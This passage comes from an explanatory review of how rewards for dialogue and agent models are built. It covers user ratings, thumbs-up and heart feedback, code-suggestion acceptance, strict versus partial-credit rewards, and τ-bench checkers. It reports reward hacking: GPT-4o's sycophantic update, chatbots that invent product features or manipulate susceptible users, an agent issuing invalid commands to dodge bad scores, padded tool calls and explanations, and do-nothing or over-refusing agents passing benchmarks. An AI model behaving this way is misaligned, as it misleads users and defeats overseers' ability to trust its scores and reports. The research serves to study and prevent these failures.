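3. Otherwise the system didn't ask, and the model's own prediction became the reward.

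Over three training runs with 2,550 dialogues in total, the system asked for a rating 454 times, or in 18% of dialogues. It asked more often during the first 50 calls, when the model had very little data. The model also allowed for mistaken ratings, so one odd answer could not change it much.

Su and colleagues (2016) compared four sources of reward by the percentage of users who reported success:

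| Source of the reward | Dialogues 400–500 | Dialogues 500–850 |
|---|---|---|
| Only calls where user and log agree | 85.0 | not run |
| Network trained on simulated callers | 89.0 | not run |
| Every user's rating | 90.7 | 87.1 |
| Learned model that asks when unsure | 91.7 | 90.9 |

The last three did not differ significantly in the first period. In the second, the learned model was significantly better than taking every rating at face value, presumably because careless answers affected it less.

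However, every number in the table is a user's verdict, and the bottom two systems were also trained on user verdicts. The comparison has no separate measure of whether callers got correct information. A policy that had only learned to leave callers with a better impression would also have scored higher. Nothing suggests that this happened, and the system's scripted replies would have made it hard, but the experiment couldn't have detected it.

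In the 2,096 calls where the learned model relied on its own prediction, it identified only 52% of the 204 that users considered failures, so roughly 98 failed calls earned the reward for success. These were about 5% of the calls it accepted as successful, and users weren't asked about them because the model's confidence was high. If the policy had learned a behaviour that the model confidently overrated, users would have had no chance to correct the rating. Auditing a small random sample of these confident cases would help.

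### Experts in place of users

Another way to deal with erratic ratings is to ask experts how well a conversation went. Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, used 200 recorded calls to a bus information line in Pittsburgh. Three experts had rated each call after every turn, from 1 (extremely unsatisfied) to 5 (satisfied). A neural network learned to predict this *interaction quality* without information about the caller's task, using signals such as the speech recogniser's confidence and whether the system had repeated a question. On new calls, its prediction was within one point of the experts' rating 94% of the time.

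Ultes then compared two rewards for a call of T turns:

success reward = 20·(1 if the task succeeded, otherwise 0) − T

quality reward = 5·(estimated quality − 1) − T

Both range from 20 down to 0 before the deduction for length, but the quality reward gives credit for calls that went fairly well. Ultes trained policies on simulated users who wanted hotels, restaurants or laptops, with different amounts of speech recognition error. Averaged over five such domains, these were the results:

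| Recognition errors | Task success: success reward | Task success: quality reward | Estimated quality: success reward | Estimated quality: quality reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 98% | 3.31 | 3.48 |
| 15% | 92% | 91% | 3.02 | 3.20 |
| 30% | 83% | 82% | 2.78 | 2.97 |

Task success stayed about the same, which is encouraging because the reward contained no information about the task. Calls got slightly shorter, and estimated quality rose by almost 0.2 points. The gain in satisfaction is much less certain, because the network that supplied the reward also estimated the quality, and simulated users have no satisfaction to measure. Ultes cites an earlier trial of the general approach with real people but did not repeat it with the new network.

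An estimate like this can also fail badly outside the setting it came from. In *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, Rojas-Barahona (2021) trained a quality estimator on the words of the Pittsburgh calls. Using the estimator as the reward in a simulated bus service with six search constraints raised task success from 81% to 97%. In simulated restaurant enquiries, the system trained with it succeeded only 44% of the time, compared with 99% for the system trained with the ordinary success reward.

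### Thumbs-up and the flattering chatbot

By 2025 the users were members of the public with their own tasks, rather than paid volunteers with made-up ones. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had 500 million weekly users, who could mark any answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April that year OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

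OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data.

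OpenAI's checks before release also failed. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in a trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers, who were the nearest thing to an independent audit, felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had been trained on the same kind of ratings. If the model had learned to win approval, that would have shown up in the trial as an improvement.

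OpenAI published no figures for how much approval rose or how much anything else fell. Meta did so for a similar experiment. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of the company's chatbot on the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so the team trained a reward model to predict which would. They combined this reward with separate ones for helpfulness and safety and varied the weight on hearts. Then they tried each version on at least a million prompts from real users:

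| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often use a heart to end a friendly conversation, which helps explain the last column. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average one to get a heart. The most heavily trained version started saying goodbye for no reason, sometimes turn after turn. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This is a clear case of reward hacking if the helpfulness score is a fair measure of the goal, but that score comes from a model trained on paid raters' preferences.

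The 28% increase is also small in absolute terms. Hearts rose from 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages, so the vast majority of messages still got no verdict.

Han and colleagues had good reasons to choose hearts. Among ten earlier models, none trained to get hearts, the reward model's score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. New users who gave more hearts on their first day were also somewhat more likely to be using the chatbot a week later. But the first result only concerns predicting hearts, and the second is a correlation among people who used a chatbot that wasn't trained to get them.

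### Rewarding accepted suggestions

Programmers' tools offer a verdict that takes no extra effort from the user. A code editor suggests the next few lines, and the programmer either presses a key to accept them or carries on typing. In September 2025 the company behind the editor Cursor described how it trains on these decisions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward, with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

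0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the best policy shows a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The −0.25 matters, because a policy with no penalty for rejections would have every reason to interrupt constantly.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore probably accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had to ignore far fewer. That is a benefit if the accepted suggestions were as useful as the old ones, which the acceptance rate doesn't measure.

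GitHub ran into this problem with its coding assistant, Copilot, which it originally optimised for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that this focus could wrongly favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. The company now also counts the characters that people accept and then keep in their code. For a related feature that suggests edits, GitHub trained on another language model's judgements and used acceptance to test each release. In the November 2025 release, the tool showed 24.5% fewer suggestions and the acceptance rate rose by 26.5%. This is similar to Cursor's result, but because acceptance wasn't the training reward, it is somewhat better evidence that the suggestions had improved.

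Cursor has since extended its method to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. The company turns users' responses into rewards and can release a retrained version every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026). In one comparison, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

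The agent also found two loopholes during training. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so the agent learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task, to avoid a bad score. Any method that discards awkward cases carries this risk, including the Cambridge group's rule of keeping only calls where the verdicts agreed. The second loophole was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since the agent couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the agent was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

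Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the users are real people trying to get something done. They say that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. This is correct, but the argument depends almost entirely on that condition. In the case of the clarifying questions, the company's monitoring revealed a problem that did not show up in the reward.

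### Approval now and benefit later

A user who gives a rating at the end of a conversation often doesn't yet know how things will turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, build their explanation on this. In simplified form, the user's rating reflects

V = Σ b(s)·U(s),

where U(s) is how good outcome s would be for the user and b(s) is how likely the user thinks it is. A policy can raise V by bringing about better outcomes. It can also raise V by making b more optimistic, and that is sometimes easier.

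The team tested this with shopping chatbots. The customer needed a product with some feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see which products had it. One chatbot learned from ratings given immediately after the conversation. The other learned from ratings given after the rater had also seen a simulated outcome of the purchase. (A language model played the rater in both cases.) Then 200 people tried the finished chatbots:

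| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility is −1 if the product lacks the required feature, 0 if the customer buys nothing, and otherwise higher the closer the price is to the cheapest suitable option. The two chatbots received almost identical immediate ratings, but the first had learned to claim features that the products didn't have. Customers couldn't check these claims before buying, which made the experiment unusually favourable to deception. The gap would presumably be smaller if they could check.

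An average rating can also hide harm to a few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes language models trained on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate that 2% while treating everyone else properly.

Sometimes the user is satisfied but someone else is harmed. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict. It also increased their trust in the model, according to the study's 2025 preprint. Waiting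 for a later rating might not help, because the user may never regret the advice and the other person in the conflict doesn't rate it.

None of this makes a log-based checker a better judge overall. The caller who forgot to ask for the address knew something that wasn't in the Cambridge log. Walker used callers' reports of completion because her group's earlier results had suggested that such reports predicted satisfaction better than a comparison with the answer key did. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI still said that user feedback is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

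Complaints are probably more informative than approval. Someone who needed a phone number and didn't get one can see the failure immediately, while someone who was politely given a wrong number may press thumbs-up. But complaints are also biased. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals because users seldom react well to them. A designer can reduce this problem by using complaints to choose which conversations an expert reads, rather than feeding the complaints directly into the reward.

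Later evidence is better but harder to train on. In its first statement about the flattering update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. But Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether people keep using a chatbot, can be much harder to predict from its responses. Simulated outcomes avoid the wait and work well for questions like whether a television has 8K resolution. But Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when the consequences unfold in stages over a long period, as they would for somebody who asked a chatbot whether to leave their job.

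## Strict and relaxed rewards compared in training

The NJFun experiment left open whether a strict or a relaxed reward produces better behaviour. Researchers have tested this by training copies of the same language model on each kind and comparing the results. Most of these models are *agents*, which act by searching a shop, calling other programs or typing commands. Neither kind of reward did better every time, and the gaps were mostly a few points. The big failures came from relaxed rewards that did not account for something the policy could easily overdo.

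### One purchase, three scores

*ShopSimulator* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated online shop that Alibaba built from real product listings. An agent reads a customer's request, searches the catalogue, opens product pages and buys one item. Annotators wrote each request around a particular product and checked that no similar product fully met the request, so a program can score any purchase by comparing it with that product.

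In one task, the customer wants badminton shoes with four attributes (genuine, cushioned, hard-wearing and unisex) and two options (blue-and-white colouring and size 40), for no more than 550 yuan. Suppose the agent orders a blue-and-white pair for 528 yuan that has three of the four attributes but is size 42.

The *loose reward* counts the requirements met and divides by the total number. It then multiplies the result by a category score, which is 1 for the right kind of product and lower for the wrong kind:

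1 × (3 + 1 + 1) / (4 + 2 + 1) = 0.71.

The *strict reward* multiplies the category score by the share of attributes met, the share of options met, and 1 or 0 for the price:

1 × 3/4 × 1/2 × 1 = 0.375.

*Full success* is 1 only if everything matches, so here it is 0.

A score of 0.71 looks generous for shoes that don't fit. The strict reward is also graded rather than binary, and differs from the loose reward mainly in falling faster. If the shoes had cost 600 yuan, the loose reward would have been 0.57 and the strict reward 0. Neither formula distinguishes serious faults from minor ones, so a pair in the right size but the wrong colour would score the same as this one.

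GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, averaged 59.5 out of 100 on the loose reward, 36.6 on the strict reward and 32.7 on full success. A perfect purchase scores 100 on all three, so GPT-5's failed attempts must have averaged about 40 on the loose reward and 6 on the strict one. The choice of score also changes which model looks best. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet scored higher than GPT-5 on the loose reward (61.5) but slightly lower on full success (31.5).

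### Training on each reward

Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, on the loose reward and on the strict reward. They did this separately in four settings. The customer either made a single request or revealed details in conversation when the agent asked, and the agent either did or didn't have a profile of the customer's tastes. (A language model played the customer in the conversations.) These are the percentages of purchases that were completely right:

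| Setting | Before training | Trained on loose reward | Trained on strict reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 14.1 | 28.1 | 30.2 |
| Single request and profile | 17.2 | 33.0 | 38.4 |
| Conversation | 6.5 | 18.6 | 22.3 |
| Conversation and profile | 13.6 | 28.4 | 28.3 |

Training on the strict reward gave better results in three settings and made no difference in the fourth. The models trained on it also scored higher on the loose reward in all four settings, for example 62.5 against 59.3 for single requests. This doesn't look like reward hacking, because a policy that had exploited the loose reward should have scored higher on it. The loose reward seems to have been a worse training signal even for improving the loose score.

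The team's explanation is that multiplication directs training towards whatever the agent does worst. For the badminton shoes, either correcting the size or supplying the missing attribute would raise the loose reward from 0.71 to 0.86. Correcting the size would double the strict reward to 0.75, while supplying the attribute would raise it only to 0.5. Options such as size were the untrained model's weakest point. In the setting with the largest gap, the agent trained on the strict reward matched 47% of options, compared with 42% for the agent trained on the loose reward.

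The differences are small, though, and the published scores have no margins of error. Good examples mattered at least as much as the choice of reward. After training to imitate 6,000 successful purchases by a stronger model, Qwen3-8B got 32.5% of single requests right, more than with either reward alone. Further training on the strict reward raised this to 38.9%.

The same combination reached 57.3% for single requests with a profile, but the agent bought something in only 83% of attempts, down from 98% after imitation alone. The drop in purchases may also be an improvement, because a customer would usually rather get no shoes than the wrong ones. The loose reward would discourage the agent from buying nothing, since that earns no credit while almost any affordable purchase in the right category earns some.

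### All or nothing for a tool call

A language model uses another program by writing a *tool call*, which gives the tool's name and some arguments, such as a weather service and the city of Paris. In *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) used a binary reward to train a model to write such calls. A response earned 1 if it set out its reasoning in the required format and if the tool and every argument matched an answer key, and 0 otherwise. They also tried two relaxed versions. One gave 0.2 for the right format even when the call was wrong, and the other added a further 0.2 for naming the right tool.

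On a standard test of tool calls, the model trained on the binary reward got 84.8% right. Adding credit for format lowered this to 83.7%, and adding credit for both format and tool name lowered it to 82.6%. On the half of the test that uses real-world data, the three scores were 80.4%, 79.6% and 76.6%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to reward hacking, in which the model learns to earn the easy credit instead of getting the whole call right. They didn't measure this, and the lower scores could have other causes.

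One possible cause lies in the training method, which most of the studies in this section share. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and training compares each attempt with the others in its group. The strength of the push towards or away from an attempt depends on its *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose all four attempts in a group fail, but two name the right tool. With partial credit, the rewards are 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. The average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A group with two correct calls and two worthless ones has rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, and its advantages are also +1, +1, −1 and −1. The designer meant the extra 0.2 for naming the right tool to be a small bonus, but when the whole group fails, dividing by the standard deviation gives it as much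 weight as the difference between success and failure.

That push may help or harm, depending on whether the model needs to learn the partial step. In *MATCH*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same size and family on different data and got the opposite result. On a different test, the model answered 60.5% correctly when trained with a binary reward and 64.3% when trained with partial credit added up over the tool's name, the argument names and their values. A third version, trained with a reward that counted arguments only if the tool was right, reached 66.7%. Under the simple sum, a call to the wrong tool can earn credit because its arguments happen to match, even though the call is useless to the user.

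The two studies differ in too many ways to tell why their results disagree. Task difficulty may be part of the reason. The model that Zhang and colleagues started from already got 77% of their test right. If their training tasks were similarly easy, most groups would have contained at least one success, and partial credit would have had less to add.

### When every attempt fails

If all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. For a binary reward and n attempts, each with probability p of success, the chance of this is

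pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a policy succeeds at a task with probability p, the chance that four independent attempts all succeed or all fail is 12.5% when p is 0.5, 66% when p is 0.1, and 96% when p is 0.99. A binary reward therefore gives little information about tasks that are much too hard or much too easy.

Before training, Qwen3-8B got only 6.5% of purchases fully right in ShopSimulator's conversations. Wang and colleagues used groups of eight attempts in training, so if the training tasks were as hard as the test, a binary reward would have left at least 58% of groups with no successes. They rejected a binary reward for this reason, arguing that it makes learning in stages difficult. Their strict reward mostly ranks purchases as full success would, but also distinguishes a purchase with one fault from one with four.

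A small reward for an early step can make a large difference on hard tasks. In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks that require several tool calls in the right order. In pilot runs, the models often picked the wrong tools, so they earned the reward for completing the task too rarely to learn much from it. The team therefore added a bonus for choosing tools that appear in the reference solution. Without this bonus, a 4-billion-parameter model's score on a test of multi-step calls fell from 29.0% to 23.0%. A similar bonus lowered scores for Zhang and colleagues, whose model had to predict only one step at a time.

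### Failures that outscore successes

Partial credit becomes a problem when a failed attempt can earn as much as a successful one. In *Terminal-RSI*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to do technical jobs by typing commands into a computer. A protected program runs many checks on the result, and the job counts as complete only if the result passes the whole test. The agent's original reward was the number of checks passed, divided by a fixed number for that type of job.

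The team examined 4,352 attempts and found that failed ones had collected 50.09% of all the reward. That share is large partly because failures were common. The average rewards, 1.01 for a success and 0.41 for a failure, imply that about seven attempts in ten failed. A more serious problem is that 158 failures scored 1 or more, about as much as a typical success. In another count, 48 failures had passed every check that ran but missed the final requirement.

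The revised reward puts completion first:

reward = S + P / (P + D),

where S is 1 for a complete job and 0 otherwise, P is the number of checks passed, and D is a constant for that type of job. The fraction is always below 1, so no failure can outscore a success. Take D = 10. Under the original rule, a failed attempt that passed 12 checks would earn 1.2, and a complete job with only 8 checks would earn 0.8. Under the revised rule they earn 0.55 and 1.44.

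Rescoring the same 4,352 attempts with the new reward cut the failures' share of the reward to 28.72%. This tests only the arithmetic, because the agent's behaviour was already fixed. Yang and colleagues then used the new reward in their final round of training, and the resulting agent beat a version trained with the old reward on three of four test suites at the same training step. They say a properly matched comparison is still needed.

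The researchers kept partial credit because it helps an agent explore. On a separate set of 46 long jobs, the untrained model completed none but earned an average of 0.21 for partial progress. After the first stage of training it still completed none, but its average rose to 0.29. A yes/no measure would have shown no difference between these two models. The final agent completed five of the jobs.

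### Eighteen calls where three would do

In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer chemistry questions using databases and calculators. A typical question requires looking up a compound's identification number and then using it to find the compound's molecular weight. The test questions needed 3.15 tool calls on average.

One of their rewards was *recall*, the share of the necessary calls that the agent made. Recall ignores unnecessary calls. *Precision*, the share of the agent's calls that were necessary, does count them. Suppose a question needs three calls. An agent that makes 18 calls, including the right three, has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.17. An agent that makes three calls and gets two right scores 0.67 on both. Recall ranks the first agent higher. A common way to combine the two measures is

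F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which gives the first agent 0.29 and the second 0.67.

After 100 steps of training on recall alone, the agent made 18.33 calls per question, about half of them repeats. Its recall for the necessary tools had risen from 86% to 98%, but its precision had fallen from 85% to 20%. In 97% of attempts it used up its allowance without answering the question. This is reward hacking by *padding*, in which a policy raises its score by adding material that the checker doesn't penalize.

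Including precision in the reward was enough to keep the agent from running out of calls before answering. Dariani and colleagues tried three rewards based on F1, and the agent never ran out with any of them. It averaged between 3.06 and 3.16 calls per question.

A penalty on extra calls can also be too strict. Abdelaziz and colleagues compared three versions for the same 4-billion-parameter model. One had no penalty for extra calls. Another penalised every call beyond the number in the reference solution. The third allowed half as many calls again before the penalty began, so a job with a four-call solution had a budget of six. The columns are three tests of tool use, each scored out of 100:

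| Penalty on extra calls | Multi-step calls | Customer service | General tool skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Beyond the reference number | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
| Beyond a budget with slack | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |

On two of the three tests, the strict limit did worse than no limit. The team allowed slack because an agent on a complicated job may need to make exploratory calls before it acts, and a reference solution leaves those calls out. The results cover only one model, and in customer service slack had a negligible advantage over no penalty. Still, they suggest that some of the calls a strict limit discourages are useful.

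### Right answers that fail an exact match

Exact matching can also reject usable answers when they contain numbers. Dariani and colleagues tried adding a reward for reporting the tools' values digit for digit. Only 57% of the numerical values matched exactly, although 92% were within 1%. The difference came mostly from rounding or formatting, and to a chemist a molecular weight of 217.1 is usually as good as 217.06.

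These false rejections multiply when the criterion requires every value to match. If a question involves three numbers and the errors are independent, the chance that all three match exactly is 0.57³, or 19%. The chance that all three are within 1% is 0.92³, or 78%. The reward would then mostly depend on how the agent wrote its numbers. Dariani and colleagues found that training with this extra reward was less stable than with any of the others, and they dropped it. (Errors in matching answers have had much more study in mathematics, which a later section covers.)

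### An experiment with a known true score

All of these studies judge the finished agent with a test that has its own gaps. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) instead chose a task simple enough for a program to compute the true score of every attempt, so they could track that score while training a model on a flawed reward.

The task concerns access rules, which organisations use to allow or block requests to their computer systems. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, the destination of the data and whether the user has broken rules before. The model has to explain a decision by naming the features responsible for it. For example, if a rule against contractors sending personal data outside the company blocks a request, the responsible features are the user's role, the type of data and the destination. The request may also include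 the time of day or the user's history, but these do not affect the decision.

There are 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a program to compute the decision for each one. To test whether a set of features explains a decision, the program holds those features fixed and varies all the others. If the decision never changes, the set is *sufficient*. A sufficient set counts as a true reason if removing any feature would make it insufficient.

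The team compared several rewards, including these four:

- **Exact** combines precision and recall, using F1, so it penalises both missing features and irrelevant ones. It also makes small deductions for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision.
- **Outcome-only** checks that the explanation states the right decision, "allow" or "block", and ignores the reasons.
- **Sufficiency** measures how far the named features settle the decision.
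- **Recall-only** measures how many of the responsible features the model named.

For a decision that rests on three features, some possible explanations would score as follows:

| Features named | Exact | Outcome-only | Sufficiency | Recall-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two of the right three | 0.80 | 1 | below 1 | 0.67 |
| The right three and five irrelevant ones | 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
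| Three irrelevant ones | 0 | 1 | below 1 | 0 |

The third row shows the loophole: naming eight features scores lower than naming two of the right three under the exact reward, but higher under sufficiency and recall. It is also easy to do, because a model can name nearly every feature without identifying which ones mattered.

All the training runs started from a model with 4 billion parameters and a true score of 0.731. These are the results after 150 steps, with the true score measured on access rules that the model hadn't seen in training:

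| Reward used in training | Final true score | Features named, early to late | Steps without signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, first run | 0.838 | 5.3 to 3.9 | 11 |
| Exact, second run | 0.905 | 4.0 to 3.8 | 24 |
| Outcome-only | 0.714 | 6.2 to 4.6 | 137 |
| Sufficiency, first run | 0.667 | 6.0 to 7.5 | 68 |
| Sufficiency, second run | 0.639 | 5.1 to 8.6 | 51 |
| Recall-only | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 | 75 |

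With sufficiency or recall as the reward, the model learned to pad its explanations. At the end of the first sufficiency run, the reward was 0.940 but the true score was 0.667. The explanations named more features in slightly fewer words, so a length check wouldn't have caught the padding. Recall-only training ended with a reward of 0.974 and a true score of 0.692. That drop in true score from 0.731 could be chance, but the gap from the runs with the exact reward is much too large to be chance.

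The outcome-only reward failed because it *saturated*, meaning that nearly every attempt earned the maximum. The model already stated the right decision almost every time, so on 137 of the 150 steps, all the attempts in a group scored 1 and had an advantage of zero. The model learned almost nothing about giving reasons despite its perfect scores.

A saturated reward can still do harm. When the experiment was repeated with different software, one outcome-only run ended 0.094 below the run with the exact reward, and the sufficiency run ended 0.093 below it. When the checker provides so little signal, the few remaining updates can move the model in directions that the checker doesn't measure.

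### Wrong scores in the right order

Some of the flawed checkers did no detectable harm, including one that used an out-of-date copy of the access rules with one rule missing. By the end of its two runs, that checker gave the model's explanations average scores of 0.619 and 0.458, but their true scores were 0.875 and 0.840. A language model acting as judge also produced a good true score, 0.865. Another checker couldn't distinguish certain related features, and its runs ended at 0.844 and 0.806, the latter slightly outside the range the team had counted as harmless.

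These checkers gave many explanations the wrong score but usually put them in the right order. Order matters more because the advantage depends on how each attempt's score compares with the group average. If a checker takes 0.3 off every score, the average also falls by 0.3 and the advantages stay the same. Training goes wrong when the checker scores the worse of two attempts higher.

Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often this would happen before they trained anything. They wrote test explanations of known quality, compared them in pairs, and counted a tie as half an error. The outcome-only checker got 50% of the pairs wrong, the same as guessing. The sufficiency checker got 21% wrong and the recall-only checker 13%, compared with 4% for the checker with the missing rule. The damage also depends on whether a checker tends to score too high or too low. For the same amount of misordering,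 checkers that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low, probably because the policy can learn to exploit generous errors, whereas harsh errors mostly waste good attempts.

The size of these effects is uncertain. In the original experiment, the model did worse with the sufficiency reward than with the exact reward, by an average of 0.218. In ten runs with the second set of software, the gap ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 and was statistically clear in seven. The team tested several explanations for why the gap was smaller, but none worked. They also trained no model larger than 4 billion parameters. A larger model might name the right features without padding, or might find a loophole that a small one misses.

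Even the exact reward depends on a choice about what makes a good explanation. The team tested its trained models on 14 real sets of access rules, where one or two features usually explain a decision. The model that had learned to pad its explanations got the highest F1, 0.779, against about 0.74 for the models trained on the exact reward. It found almost every relevant feature, which on these rules outweighed the irrelevant ones it added. An administrator who wanted a short, accurate reason might rank the models differently.

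A designer can apply the same test to a relaxed criterion before training by asking which attempts it would newly reward and which others those attempts would outrank. Credit for naming the right tool is fairly safe if a complete call always earns more, because the model has to name the tool anyway. Removing the penalty for extra calls or extra reasons is riskier, since adding things is usually easier than choosing the right ones. The same relaxation can be safe for one part of an answer and wrong for another. In a chemistry answer, a tolerance of 1% is sensible for a compound's molecular weight but would accept thousands of other compounds if applied to its identification number.

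## Customer-service agents scored by the final state of a database

An agent that handles returns or flight changes does its work by altering records, so a program can judge it by comparing the altered records with an answer key. The best-known test of this kind is τ-bench. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the announcement of a later version, it has become the de facto standard since the company launched it in June 2024. (Sierra also builds customer-service agents.)

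The original benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each one, a language model plays a customer, following a written brief about who the customer is and what they want. The agent talks to this simulated customer, uses tools to look up and change records, and has to follow the company's rulebook. The checker then applies two tests, which Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, describe:

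1. The final database must be identical to the one in the answer key.
2. The agent's messages must contain any information the task requires, such as a price. The checker simply searches for the right characters.

An attempt scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise. This strict criterion, like the exact query match in NJFun, works in tests but not on live calls.

### Returning an air purifier

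*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes excerpts from two attempts at a retail task in which a customer called Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. The agent asks for a name and postcode, finds the order, and checks what to return and where to send the refund. The customer confirms that only the air purifier should be returned, with the refund through PayPal. The agent then calls the tool that registers a return. The attempt passes if the answer key contains the same return, and would have failed if the agent had returned the whole order.

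Nothing else about the conversation affects the score. The agent can be curt, ask for the order number three times, or take far longer than necessary. Johnson may leave without knowing when the money will arrive, unless the task lists that as required information. The agent could even skip the identity check or misstate the shop's rules and still pass, as long as the final database is correct.

One benefit of this narrowness is that success depends, as Sierra stresses, on whether the agent made the correct updates, such as freezing a bank card, and not on how convincing it sounded. An agent that promises Johnson a refund but never registers the return scores 0. If the reward were a thumbs-up from the customer, the same agent might well score 1.

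### Eight successes out of eight

A shop gets much the same request from many customers, so it matters whether an agent that succeeded once will succeed again. The benchmark's measure of this is *pass^k*, the chance that the agent succeeds on every one of k tries at a task, averaged over the tasks. If the chance of success on one try is p and the tries are independent, the chance of k successes in a row is pᵏ. For p = 0.9 and k = 8,

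0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43.

So an agent that passes each task nine times out of ten has only a 43% chance of passing it eight times running.

The average success rate doesn't determine pass^k, though. An agent that always passes nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 90%. The measure favours consistent agents, including those that consistently benefit from a fault in the checker.

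### Credit for doing nothing

Some τ-bench tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should look up the ticket and refuse. The correct final database is the same as the starting one, and the task doesn't list any information the agent must give the customer. An agent that returns an empty response therefore passes.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested that agent in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o, and 6% of the retail tasks. Another trivial agent, which printed out all the data, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because its output contained the characters that a few more tasks required.

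An agent that does nothing gets the same result every time, so its scores are the same for any k. An agent with an 88% chance of passing each airline task would have a pass^8 of 36%, slightly below the do-nothing agent's score.

An agent that refuses for the wrong reason, or gives up because it can't find the booking, gets the same credit as one that understood the rules. This is a more realistic problem than a silent agent, which nobody would put on a help desk. Training on this score could make the problem worse. Suppose an agent can't tell which airline requests the rules allow. If it refuses them all, it passes 38% of the tasks. If it tries to carry them all out, it can pass at most the other 62%. If it gets every detail right in half of those, it passes 31% of all tasks, so the reward would push it towards refusing every request.

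One fix is to require an action as well as the right final state. *Tau3 Bench*, an anonymous guide to the benchmark's code, describes telecom tasks that do this. When the right outcome is a transfer to human staff, the agent has to make the transfer. Sierra reports that τ³-bench, which came out in March 2026, corrects answers, reduces ambiguities and tightens criteria in the older domains. Sierra's announcement gives no new score for an agent that does nothing.

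The fault persisted in τ²-bench, the June 2025 version. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review one agent's attempts at 112 of its retail tasks. The experts disagreed with the checker on 11, including 3 that it had wrongly passed. In one, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without registering either return. The attempt passed because the database hadn't changed and the answer key didn't require a return.

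### Correct behaviour that fails

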